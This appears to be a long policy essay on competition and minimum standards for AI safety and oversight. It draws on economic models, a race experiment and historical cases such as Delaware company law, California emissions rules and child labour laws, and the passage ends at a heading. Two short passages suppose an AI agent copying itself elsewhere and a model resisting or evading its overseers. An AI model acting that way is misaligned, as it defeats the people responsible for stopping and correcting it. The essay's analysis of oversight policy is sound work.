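In some cases each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait, and both release early only because each fears the other will release first. A public agreement might then be enough to make them wait. If a firm would gain by releasing early even when its rival waits, only a binding rule will stop it.

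Competition can also make firms release products too late. When two products are very similar, a firm can learn whether its own is safe from its rival's release, without releasing anything itself. If tests are poor, each firm may wait for the other to release first, and neither finds out. According to Choi and colleagues, firms tend to release too early when the probability that the products are unsafe is fairly low. As that probability rises, the problem becomes that firms wait for each other. When it is very high, neither firm releases in the first period, whether they compete or cooperate.

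Waiting of this kind may be another reason OpenAI and Cursor introduced automated checks for coding agents after Anthropic did, since they could first see how Anthropic's users fared.

Making firms pay for harm solves only part of the problem. Choi and colleagues calculate that a single firm's interest matches society's if the firm pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. For example, a firm that keeps a quarter of the value its product creates should pay for a quarter of the damage. But two firms that both pay the right share still compete for the head start, so they see a case for direct rules based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act.

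A rule that made firms test their products before release would prevent the early releases, but it would help less where only real use exposes the faults. The model also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe product prevents any further harm. This assumption is more realistic for a chatbot that gives bad answers than for an AI agent that has copied itself elsewhere or given attackers a way into a company's systems.

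### An experiment with 338 people

The people who run AI companies may not calculate as these models suppose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 online participants play a simplified race in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round both chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more at once:

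| | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **You play Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a fixed probability of ending with each further round. The player who had gone farthest won 100, or the two players split it if they were level. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

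In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe earn 68 each before setbacks. After setbacks, they earn on average about 61 each when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. A rule requiring Safe would therefore have slightly lowered the earnings of a pair of Unsafe players in the 10% group and greatly raised them in the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han also find that, among simple strategies, mutual Unsafe play is stable at 10% and 60%, while at 90% players do best to start with Safe and then copy the opponent.

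The participants did not follow this pattern. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people followed their opponent. If the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the participant's odds of playing Unsafe next were 80 to 90% higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

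People who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this finding is less secure than the paper's title suggests. The effect of position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it depended on the player's choice in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the effect to a fear of falling behind. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a losing player could collect the higher payment for Unsafe and risk nothing unless they caught up.

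Because these patterns came from exploratory analysis, a new experiment would have to confirm them. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group of people choosing without competition. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the economic models the danger also falls on competitors.

The experiment did not test a minimum standard, and Fernández Domingos and Han leave monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to later work. A simple extension would let each pair vote in secret on banning Unsafe before the race begins, much as hockey players voted on helmets. Players who expected mutual Unsafe play should narrowly reject the ban at a maximum risk of 10% and accept it at 60%. If participants at 60% voted for the ban but played Unsafe whenever it failed, their behavior would match how AI companies describe their own.

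## Whether a minimum should bind the model maker, the deployer or both

The races described so far are between firms that sell the same kind of product, but most AI products pass through at least two companies. A model maker trains a general-purpose model, and a deployer adapts it for hospitals, law firms or travel agencies. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that lawmakers need to work out which of the past decade's AI rules still fit general-purpose models, and advises them on choosing whom to regulate.

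The deployer is an obvious choice because it knows how people will use the product. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer objects to binding only the deployer. He argues that if the law required restaurants to inspect every ingredient but placed no requirements on their suppliers, the suppliers could relax their own checks. Similarly, a minimum standard that covers only one company might lead another to do less.

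### A weak minimum on one firm

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) models this worry formally. The maker first brings the technology to some level of safety, and the deployer, called a "specialist" in the paper, then adds to it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

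Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of what it adds. If the maker adds *m* and the specialist adds *d*, the maker earns

2(m + d) − m²

and the specialist earns

2(m + d) − d².

Without a rule, each firm adds 1 unit of safety, because going further would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Total safety is then 2, and each firm earns 3.

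Suppose a law requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 1.8 and holds only the specialist responsible. The product already exceeds that level, but the law changes what happens if the maker adds nothing. Without the law, the specialist would still add only 1, and the maker's profit would fall to 2. Under the law, the specialist has to supply all 1.8. The maker then collects 3.6, half the revenue, at no cost, so it adds nothing. The specialist pays 3.24 for its work and earns 0.36, which is still better than leaving the market, so safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

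The same thing happens at any minimum above 1.5 and below 2. With a minimum of θ, a maker that adds nothing earns 2θ, which is more than its usual 3 only if θ is above 1.5. At a lower minimum, the maker behaves as it did before. At 2 or above, the product has to be at least as safe as it was without the minimum.

In this model, the dangerous minimums are those set slightly below current practice. Such a minimum also becomes a maximum, although the specialist never wanted to do less. Legislators may be tempted to start with one because it seems to burden nobody.

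A second minimum, requiring the maker to add at least 1, restores safety to 2. A minimum of 0.7 would not be enough, because the maker would cut its contribution to 0.7 and earn 3.11, and safety would stay at 1.8. The minimum has to reach about 0.78 before withdrawing stops being worthwhile for the maker.

### Why both firms may want to be bound

Stricter rules have very different effects depending on whom they bind. In the table, "product" means a minimum standard for the finished product that the specialist alone is responsible for meeting.

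| Rule | Maker adds | Specialist adds | Safety | Maker earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Product 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Product 1.8, maker 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Maker 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Product 4 | 1.17 | 2.83 | 4 | 6.63 | 0 |
| Product 4, maker 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Together, the firms earn most when each adds 2. Neither will add 2 on its own, because it would pay the full cost of its work but receive only half the revenue. If the maker added 2, the specialist would still add only 1, and the maker would earn less than before. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise, and the maker knows this, so it would not keep its own promise either.

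When minimums bind both the model maker and the deployer, each can rely on the other to meet its minimum. Safety doubles, and each firm's profit rises from 3 to 4. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

But the maker would earn even more if the law bound only the specialist. With a minimum of 4 on the product alone, the maker does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes the entire profit of 6.63. A maker that wants the law to regulate uses of AI rather than models may therefore be protecting its earnings, though it could also be right about where the danger is. A minimum on the maker alone never lowers safety in this model. In the example, it costs the maker 1 and gives the specialist 2, so the two would probably disagree about it.

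Firms might also get some of the mutual gain without a law. If an inspector can measure what each firm adds, a court probably can too, so the firms could write the same minimums into their contract. The model allows only contracts that divide revenue in fixed proportions, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other contracts might work differently. A law would still be useful where a maker sells to thousands of deployers on standard terms, or where accidents hurt outsiders whom neither firm has to compensate.

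### When the harm should not occur

A maker can reduce its safety effort only if it was already making some. If customers pay nothing extra for safety, neither firm adds any without a rule, so even a weak minimum on the specialist is an improvement. The warning therefore applies mainly to kinds of safety that buyers value, such as resistance to attack, and much less to approval prompts that buyers find annoying.

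The range of harmful minimums also depends on how the firms split the revenue. If the maker received only a quarter of it, the maker would contribute less to begin with, and the harmful range would shrink to minimums between 1.75 and 2. Some weak minimums still lower safety when the firms can renegotiate the split once they know the law. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of the game and found such minimums under each of three ways of bargaining.

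In those versions, the firms also choose how well the product performs. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of the kind used here, there is always a weak minimum on the specialist that lowers safety if both firms would otherwise invest in both safety and performance. In some of their simulations where the rule bound only the specialist, the maker invested only in performance.

This analysis is theoretical, and Laufer cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. Its formal results also cover only one maker and one specialist, so they leave out competition among deployers, who might behave differently if safety helped them win customers from each other.

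### Several deployers in competition

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models that competition. One maker supplies several firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves the agencies money but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agencies pay for them. Both the maker and the agencies can make accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training.

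Competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so the industry gains less than the firm does. Suppose there are five firms, their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, each product then gets about 53% more safety investment than would be most profitable for the industry.

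That is not necessarily too much for the public. In the same example, investment is about 3% below what would be best for firms and customers together, even before counting any harm to customers that the firms do not pay for. With closer competition, it can exceed that level. Either way, this is the opposite of a race to the bottom, and it happens because accidents cost the deployer money. The pressure to invest would be weaker where most of the harm falls on others.

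The maker, by contrast, may invest too little. It pays for its own safety work but has to negotiate with each deployer separately for a share of the benefit, even though the deployers would together be willing to pay for more. If the maker captures half the benefit through flat fees, and the usefulness of its safety data to deployers grows with the square root of the amount, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. This holds as long as the deployers still add safety data of their own. The products are no less safe in this case, because the deployers make up the difference, but each deployer pays for work that the maker could have done once for all of them.

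A moderate minimum on the maker can therefore raise the industry's profit, but a minimum on deployers is more likely to lower it, since they may already spend more on safety than is most profitable for the industry. In Tsoy's model, neither minimum lowers safety, though a very strict minimum could drive firms out of the market or stop them from using AI.

A weak minimum on deployers does no harm in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model to that model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Tsoy's model, the firms agree on the fee after the maker has invested, so a maker that invests less has a less valuable AI model to sell.

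A change to the two-firm example shows this. Suppose the specialist pays the maker a flat fee, agreed after the maker's work is done, that splits the remaining profit equally. The specialist now keeps all the revenue from its own work and adds 2, so safety without a rule is 3. Under a minimum of 2.9 on the specialist, the maker earns 3 if it adds 1 as before and only 1.6 if it adds nothing, so it has no reason to withdraw its contribution.

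In practice, a maker finishes training a model before it sells access, but supplies warnings, fixes and technical support after the customer has signed. If a law on deployers gives makers a reason to do less, they would probably cut that later support first.

Tsoy also finds that splitting a given amount of liability differently between maker and deployer changes only the fees. If the maker has to pay more of the damages, it charges more for the model, and safety stays the same. This holds only if the firms bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the price. Tsoy's analysis also excludes catastrophic risks, where damages could exceed what the maker's customers could ever pay, so the maker could hardly pass them on.

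### Who can do which part of the oversight

Neither model is specifically about people overseeing AI agents. In both, the deployer can make up for work the maker leaves undone, but this is only partly true of oversight. The maker can build a stop control, keep readable logs and warn customers where the agent tends to fail. The deployer can choose and train the people who watch the agent, and give them enough time. Laufer describes a similar division for software that summarises doctors' notes. The maker handles general evaluation, safeguards and documentation, while the software company handles clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. The software company cannot easily find weaknesses it inherits from the model.

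Clearer logs can reduce the need for human review, and a deployer can partly make up for a confusing log by paying people to spend longer reading it. In the comparison of two AI systems described near the beginning, one needed about a third more human review than the other to be equally dependable. A law that required only deployers to reach that level of dependability would let a maker sell the system that needs more review and leave its customers to pay the reviewers. The warning from Laufer and colleagues is most plausible in this situation.

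If an agent runs on the maker's servers and the maker provides no way to interrupt it, the deployer cannot solve the problem by hiring more people. A deployer that had to show its staff can stop the agent would need to buy a different one, so even a law that bound only deployers would put pressure on the maker. But if the law only required a trained person to be on duty, the deployer could comply even if that person had no way to stop the agent.

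The deployer's duty could also be worded as a staffing rule, which applies to what the deployer does itself, whereas the minimum in the model applies to the finished product. If the specialist in the original example had to add at least 1.5 whatever the maker did, the maker would still add 1, because doing less would reduce its revenue, and safety would rise to 2.5. A staffing rule therefore avoids the maker's withdrawal, but it may also require hours of reading that a better log would have made unnecessary.

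It makes sense to give the model maker and the deployer each the duties that only it can perform, and to test whether the deployer's staff can use the maker's controls. The European Union's AI Act places duties on both. Many products also involve a third organization. For example, the person who checks a summary of a doctor's notes may work for the hospital rather than the software company. If the law bound only the hospital, the model maker and the software company might leave oversight to the hospital's staff.

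Deployers can avoid a minimum that binds only the maker by switching to a downloadable model from a company outside the law's reach. Tsoy calculates that products built on freely available models are generally less safe if nobody upstream pays for additional safety training. A duty on the deployer would still apply to those products.

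## Delaware company law and California car emissions

A minimum standard for AI oversight applies only within the jurisdiction of the government that sets it. Whether a company can escape a law by moving depends on what makes the law apply to it. American companies follow the company law of the state where they register, and they can easily register in another state. Car emission rules apply where dealers sell the car, so a carmaker that relocates must still meet them to sell to the same customers. These cases are behind the terms "Delaware effect" and "California effect", though neither fits its label perfectly.

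### How companies choose their law

When shareholders sue a company's managers for breaching their duties, American courts apply the law of the state where the company is registered, even if it has no office there. A company can later change states by setting up a subsidiary in the new state and merging into it, which usually requires approval from the board and from shareholders with a majority of the votes, as Kahan explains in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* (2023). Its staff, buildings and customers stay where they are. Kahan cites a count of 607 such moves between 1995 and 2013.

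New Jersey was the first state to profit heavily from this freedom. From the late 1880s it let companies own shares in other companies, which most states forbade, and the great industrial combinations registered there. Delaware copied much of New Jersey's law in 1899. In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, signed strict laws against monopolies, and companies turned to Delaware. New Jersey repealed most of those laws within a few years, but the companies did not come back.

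Delaware has long depended on taxes and fees from registered businesses, which supplied 26.6% of the state's net revenue in the year to June 2026, according to Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026). That dependence helps Delaware attract companies. A state that would face a budget crisis if companies left is unlikely to turn its law against them, as Romano argues in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (2014). Delaware also has a specialised court for company disputes, the Court of Chancery, and a long record of decisions well known to lawyers.

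### Do investors punish bad law?

William Cary, a law professor and former head of the US securities regulator, argued in 1974 that states were in a "race for the bottom" with Delaware in the lead. He reasoned that managers decide where a company registers, so states that want registration fees please managers at the shareholders' expense. Cary proposed a federal minimum. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose state law let managers exploit them. Such a company would find it harder to raise money and might be taken over, after which its managers would lose their jobs. Winter concluded that managers would choose states whose law protected shareholders in order to protect themselves.

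An invented example shows where they disagree. Suppose a lax law lowers the value of a $10 billion company by 1%, or $100 million, and gives its chief executive extra job security worth $5 million. An executive who owns 1% of the shares loses $1 million on them but gains $4 million overall. A founder who owns 60% and is about to sell shares to the public loses $60 million, and will choose the stricter law. Winter's argument depends on the threat of a takeover or a shareholder vote to restrain the executive. Kahan concludes that the more careful members of each camp differ only in degree, because both accept that managers sometimes get rules that reduce a company's value.

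Researchers have tried to answer this question using share prices and company values. Several of the studies below use Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets.

| What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Share prices when companies announced a move to another state (eight studies) | Average rise of 1.28% |
| Value of Delaware and other companies, 1981–1996 (Daines) | Delaware companies worth 5% more |
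| The same, 1991–2000 (Subramanian) | 2.8% more, with no significant difference in the last years |
| Mergers that moved assets into or out of Delaware (Anderson and Manns) | No measurable difference |
| Share prices around 40 state laws that hindered takeovers (Karpoff and Malatesta) | Fall of about 0.4% |

Romano interprets the first two results as showing that Winter was right. The price rises are evidence against the simplest version of Cary's charge, since investors should not welcome a move that helps managers exploit them. But shareholders have to approve a move, so managers may propose whichever state suits managers best among those shareholders will accept. Kahan calls the result a "crawl upwards". The studies also miss every case in which managers blocked a move that would have helped investors.

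Comparisons of company value have a different weakness, which is that better companies may choose Delaware without becoming better because of it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* describes a 16-year study in which Delaware companies first appeared more valuable, then less valuable once the researchers added more statistical controls and included companies registered abroad. Because the result is so sensitive to these choices, it is weak evidence for either side.

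Takeover laws are the best evidence for Cary's view, because they protect managers from being replaced and spread to more than forty states. Yet Delaware adopted them late and in a milder form. Local companies that feared a hostile bid usually asked for these laws, and legislators worried about local jobs. When Pennsylvania passed an especially severe one, large investors pressed companies to opt out, and most public companies did. This investor pressure is the mechanism Winter described, but it worked only because the law allowed companies to opt out.

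Even if Winter is right about company law, his argument does not apply to AI oversight. Romano points out that managers and shareholders bear nearly all the costs of bad company law, so the share price can reflect them. When an AI agent harms someone outside the company, the share price falls only by what investors expect the company to pay or to lose in sales.

### Most states hardly competed

Both sides had assumed that states were racing. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, found that no state except Delaware made significant efforts to attract public companies. Most had little to gain because they charged either a small flat fee or a tax on business done in the state, which a company owes wherever it registers. Few wanted a political fight over creating a court like Delaware's, which in most states would require a constitutional amendment.

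Romano answers that states compete defensively, by updating their laws to keep the companies they have. Many do update them, but 32 states use a version of the same model act, which lawyers in the American Bar Association maintain. Magnuson (2020) argues in *The Race to the Middle* that states copy laws because a familiar law has known risks, suits companies that operate in several states, and is less likely to provoke federal intervention.

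This evidence weakens Vogel and Kagan's claim that Delaware's minimum standards became the upper limit for other states. According to Kahan, New York and California kept outdated provisions for years, such as requiring more than a simple majority to approve a merger. States that feared losing companies would have repealed them.

Nevada is an exception. It raised its top annual tax on companies from $85 to $11,100 in 2003 and offered directors unusually strong protection from lawsuits. According to Kahan, it attracted 6 to 7% of the companies that register outside their home state. Barzuza and Smith found that Nevada companies had to correct their published accounts more often than similar Delaware companies. That suggests harm, but many of the Nevada companies were small and young, and perhaps could not afford the controls that catch accounting errors early. They were also not worth significantly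 less than companies in other states.

### Delaware loosens its law

Competition became more serious in January 2024, when the Court of Chancery cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Tesla moved its registration to Texas that June, and Texas opened a statewide business court in September. Bloomberg Government reports in *Delaware High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Law Power Shift* (2026) that Delaware's governor fast-tracked a new law after Meta disclosed that it might leave Delaware too.

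Delaware's Senate Bill 21, which took effect in March 2025, mainly concerns deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. The state's courts previously gave such a deal their most lenient review only if both independent directors and the other shareholders approved it. For most deals, either approval is now enough. The law also narrows the definition of a controlling shareholder and limits the company records that investors can demand.

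Texas went further in May by letting listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of their stock, that shareholders must hold to sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion. Nevada revised its law the same month.

Senate Bill 21 is the clearest case here of a government lowering a standard to keep companies. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes that the law was widely seen as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of leaving. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in February 2026. A few days later, the state's chief justice was due to give a talk with "Avoiding a Race to the Bottom" in its subtitle.

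It is less clear whether the change did harm. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, found that Delaware companies lost about 1.4% of their value relative to large companies registered elsewhere when legislators announced the bill. The losses were concentrated in companies with large shareholders or special voting shares, where one would expect a law on controlling shareholders to hurt. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) found that Delaware companies and those registered elsewhere moved similarly between the bill's introduction and its signing. That comparison covers more than five weeks, long enough for other news to hide a 1.4% effect, so the first result deserves somewhat more weight.

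Investors seem indifferent to the departures themselves. The SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's *Corporate Law History* (2026) reports an average price change of −0.22% across 47 recent relocation announcements, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The departures are also few. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) lists a little over 30 larger public companies that left Delaware between January 2024 and July 2026, and about five that arrived. Among larger companies making initial public offerings, Delaware's share fell to 77% in 2025, then recovered to 87% in the first half of 2026. Supporters of Senate Bill 21 can credit the law, while opponents can argue that no exodus was coming. Some companies may have left to save money. Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026) summarises an argument that Delaware's annual tax is like a perpetual payment.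 For a company that pays $250,000 a year and discounts future costs at 8%, the tax amounts to about $3.1 million today.

Events in Texas show why companies value Delaware's dependence on the income from registering them. In November 2026, Texas voters replaced the three Republican judges on the court that hears appeals from the business court and elected a Democratic governor, who will choose the business court's judges in 2028. Companies that moved to Texas for friendlier law may not keep it, and the state would lose little registration income if they left.

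Congress never passed the federal company law Cary wanted, but it did set minimum standards for parts of company law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to have more independent boards and audits of their internal financial controls. These duties apply to companies that sell shares to the American public, so states cannot compete by relaxing them, and Tesla could not avoid them by moving to Texas.

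### Why California's car standards spread

Emission rules for cars work the same way, because they depend on where the car is sold. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars, but exempted California, which had already acted against the smog in Los Angeles. California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for its standards, and the law gives the agency only limited grounds to refuse. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

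Carmakers had resisted regulation, but once several states were considering different emissions standards in the mid-1960s, they preferred a single federal rule. They got most of what they wanted, but had to accept an exemption for California.

The political scientist David Vogel named the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). In his account, Congress repeatedly brought national standards closer to California's and let the state go further, which it did. Trade also spread strict standards to Europe. German carmakers had already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in the United States, so Germany could press for strict European rules in the 1980s at little cost to its own industry. French and Italian manufacturers, which sold more small cars and exported fewer to America, resisted.

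California's strict emissions standard spread mostly because other governments copied it, although the label "California effect" suggests that carmakers found it cheaper to build every car to that standard. For many years, carmakers built "California cars" and dirtier "49-state cars" for the rest of the country. In 1998, after several northeastern states had begun to adopt California's rules, carmakers agreed to sell cleaner cars across the country to keep the rules from spreading further.

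In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW accepted California emissions limits stricter than those the federal government was planning. But General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the federal government in court.

California's right to set stricter emissions rules also depends on the federal government. In June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions of Congress cancelling waivers for California's rules on electric car sales and on trucks, and California and other states sued. The EPA later sent Congress four more waivers, for cars, trucks and garden equipment, under the same procedure. On September 2, 2026, a federal judge blocked the EPA from doing so (Shepardson, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, 2026). The procedure generally lets Congress cancel rules but not orders, and the EPA had reclassified the waivers as rules. The judge called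 the agency's defence of the reclassification "mind-numbing word calisthenics" (Mindock, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*, 2026). Her order is preliminary and concerns the four waivers, so it does not settle the dispute over the 2025 resolutions.

Shepardson writes that California would indefinitely lose its power to regulate tailpipe emissions if the federal government wins. The federal standard would then be the strictest allowed as well as the minimum required.

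### When a strict rule spreads

The legal scholar Anu Bradford set out five conditions in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which explains why companies often follow European Union rules worldwide:

1. The government controls access to a large market.
2. It has the capacity to enforce its rules.
3. It is willing to be strict.
4. The rule applies to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers.
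5. The company cannot make different versions for different places, or would lose too much by doing so.

California met the first four conditions for cars. It had the technical skill to help expose Volkswagen in 2015 for installing software that cleaned the exhaust properly only during tests. California was weakest on the fifth condition, as the 49-state cars show. Delaware's law does not meet the fourth at all.

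For AI agents, the first and third conditions depend on politics, and California and the European Union plausibly meet both. Enforcement is harder because an inspector can measure a car's exhaust more easily than a reviewer's attention.

The fourth condition holds for a rule on agents sold to consumers, but business customers can move more easily. A bank with offices in several countries could have its agents run, on paper, by its office in the country with the weakest oversight rules. A developer's internal use of agents for AI research is even closer to the Delaware case, because no sale takes place and the computers can be almost anywhere. A government with a large market could cover this internal use by making oversight during development a condition of selling the finished model.

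The fifth condition depends on whether following a strict oversight rule everywhere costs less than maintaining separate versions. Suppose a seller earns $1 billion in markets without the rule, and following it there would cost 3% of that revenue, or $30 million. If a regional switch costs $1 million to build and maintain, the seller will obey the rule only where it must. If separate versions instead require a second training run at $500 million, selling one strict model worldwide is far cheaper.

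The same law could therefore spread in part:

| Oversight rule | What the seller would have to vary by region | Likely to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks before risky actions | An account setting | No |
| A trained person is on duty | Staffing at the customer's office | No |
| Logs are clear enough to review | Shared software, though storage can differ | Probably |
| A person can stop the agent at any time | Shared software and server design | Probably |
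| The model does not resist or evade its overseers | Training | Yes, if late adjustments are not enough |
| The model passes tests before release | Release dates | Partly |

Most of a model's cost comes from its main training, but a seller can change some behaviour afterwards with cheaper training, filters or standing instructions. If a seller can comply with a rule this way, the rule may stay local even though it concerns the model itself. Testing requirements spread only in part. A company can release a model elsewhere while it waits for approval, but if testing reveals a fault, the company will probably fix it for everyone.

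Approval settings appear easy to vary. Anthropic has set different defaults for different subscription plans, and GitHub lets employers choose their own, so a seller could also vary approvals by country.

Privacy rules have led to both regional and worldwide changes. After Italy's data protection authority intervened against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users and an objection form for Europeans. It also gave users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of training. Companies can also keep a product out of a market. Meta said in 2024 that it would not offer the European Union a model that could process images, because of regulatory uncertainty. These cases concern privacy and market access, so they are only indirect evidence about oversight, but they fit the expectation that companies vary their practices by region when doing so costs little.

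When companies follow a rule only where it is required, other governments can still copy it, as they did with California's car standards. Other states have also begun to pass frontier AI laws resembling California's. Approval rules would probably have to spread this way, one legislature at a time.

### How often reviews find a race

In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) reviewed research on labour, the environment, company law and banking. They argue that a regulatory race requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules in order to influence those moves. They found that both conditions rarely hold, which agrees with Vogel and Kagan's older review. The two cases here show how one condition can hold without the other. For a century, companies could cheaply change where they were registered, yet most states took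 little interest. States took a great interest in cars, but carmakers could not avoid a rule by moving a factory.

Writing about American environmental law in 1996, Swire argued that competition among states would probably cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum standards. Researchers who find no race may therefore be observing states that federal standards have already stopped from racing. Oversight of AI agents has few binding minimum standards so far, so it is a better place to look for a race than most of the fields in these reviews, but its record is much shorter.

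## Child labour, low wages and the Fair Labor Standards Act

If federal minimum standards have kept American states from racing to the bottom, the effect should be easiest to see in a field where Congress set such standards late. Before 1938 each state wrote its own rules on wages, working hours and child labour, while factories sold their goods all over the country. The Fair Labor Standards Act of that year created a national minimum wage, required extra pay for long hours and restricted child labour, but let states set stricter rules. The federal minimum wage has not risen since 2009, so the Act is also a test of what happens when a minimum standard is not updated.

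### Cotton mills in two regions

American cotton manufacturing grew up in New England, but by the early twentieth century it was moving south, where labour was cheaper and the law less strict. By 1937 the South employed 77% of the industry's workers, according to census figures digitised for *Assault on the Low-Wage Economy* (Wu, 2025). Those workers received 73% of the industry's wages, so they earned on average about 17% less than cotton workers elsewhere. In lumber, by the same calculation, southern workers earned less than half as much as those elsewhere.

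Child labour laws also differed between states. By 1918 every state had one, but North Carolina let children work from the age of 12, while Congress wanted a limit of 14 for factories. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the federal government told the U.S. Supreme Court that whenever a state considered a stricter law, its manufacturers objected that they could not compete with those in a neighbouring state without one. It said legislators had repealed good laws for that reason, and had defeated or postponed others "time and again". The government's lawyers doubted that child labour was cheaper, but legislators had acted on the argument anyway, and even a mistaken belief about costs can hold back a law.

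The government was trying to win a case, and the longer record is less bleak. Feigenbaum and Russo write in *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor* that most states passed age limits between 1880 and 1920, and that child labour fell dramatically. Standards were mostly rising, though perhaps more slowly than they would have without the competition. This pattern is closer to Vogel and Kagan's political drag than to a race to the bottom.

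The delays hurt children only if the laws worked. Child labour might have fallen anyway as families grew richer and machines took over simple tasks. Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, compared children on either side of the legal age, in states with and without a limit, and concluded that the limits had contributed little to the decline. Bugni (2012), in *Child labor legislation*, warned that comparisons between states before and after such laws can mislead.

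Feigenbaum and Russo then used complete census returns from 1880 to 1930, rather than the samples earlier researchers had used, and found that the laws had large effects in urban areas but not rural areas. This result deserves more weight because a complete count makes it easier to detect a change in a small group, such as working 13-year-olds in one state. The delays therefore probably kept some city children at work. The evidence is weaker for southern cotton mills because many of them stood in their own villages.

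### Why the states could not settle it themselves

A state with strict labour laws had no good way to protect its mills. By the 1930s the Supreme Court had interpreted the Constitution as preventing states from banning goods made under poor conditions elsewhere. As the government pointed out in *United States v. Darby* (1941), even a ban would have done little, because a state could not protect its producers' sales in other states. If a Massachusetts mill sold nine tenths of its cloth outside Massachusetts, a ban would have protected only the remaining tenth of its sales.

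States also tried to act together. In 1934 delegates from seven northeastern states signed a compact on minimum wages, but few of their legislatures ratified it. No southern state took part, so even full ratification would not have stopped the northern mills' main competitors from paying less.

For much of this period, states could not legally set minimum wages. *The Rise of American Minimum Wages, 1912-1968* (Fishback and Seltzer, 2020) reports that fifteen states passed minimum wage laws for women and young people between 1912 and 1922. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that such laws violated the freedom to make contracts, and it did not reverse that ruling until 1937.

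The cotton industry briefly had a common standard. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, companies negotiated codes of fair competition for their industries. The cotton code abolished child labour and set a 40-hour week and a minimum weekly wage of $13 in the North and $12 in the South (32.5 and 30 cents an hour). The government rarely punished violations, and in May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the whole system.

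The wage cuts and longer hours that followed are the best evidence that competition was holding standards down. In 1935 about 40% of government contractors, employing 1.5 million workers, cut wages below the standards in the codes or lengthened hours beyond them, according to *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, by the Labor Department's former historian Grossman. The government had to give each contract to the lowest bidder, so a contractor that kept to the old code risked losing to one that didn't. During the 1936 election campaign, a girl in Massachusetts got a note to President Roosevelt saying that her sewing factory had cut the pay of 200 workers from $11 a week to between $4 and $6. The Depression made such cuts easier by leaving employers with plenty of desperate applicants, but many of these firms had managed to pay more under a common rule.

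### Congress tries twice

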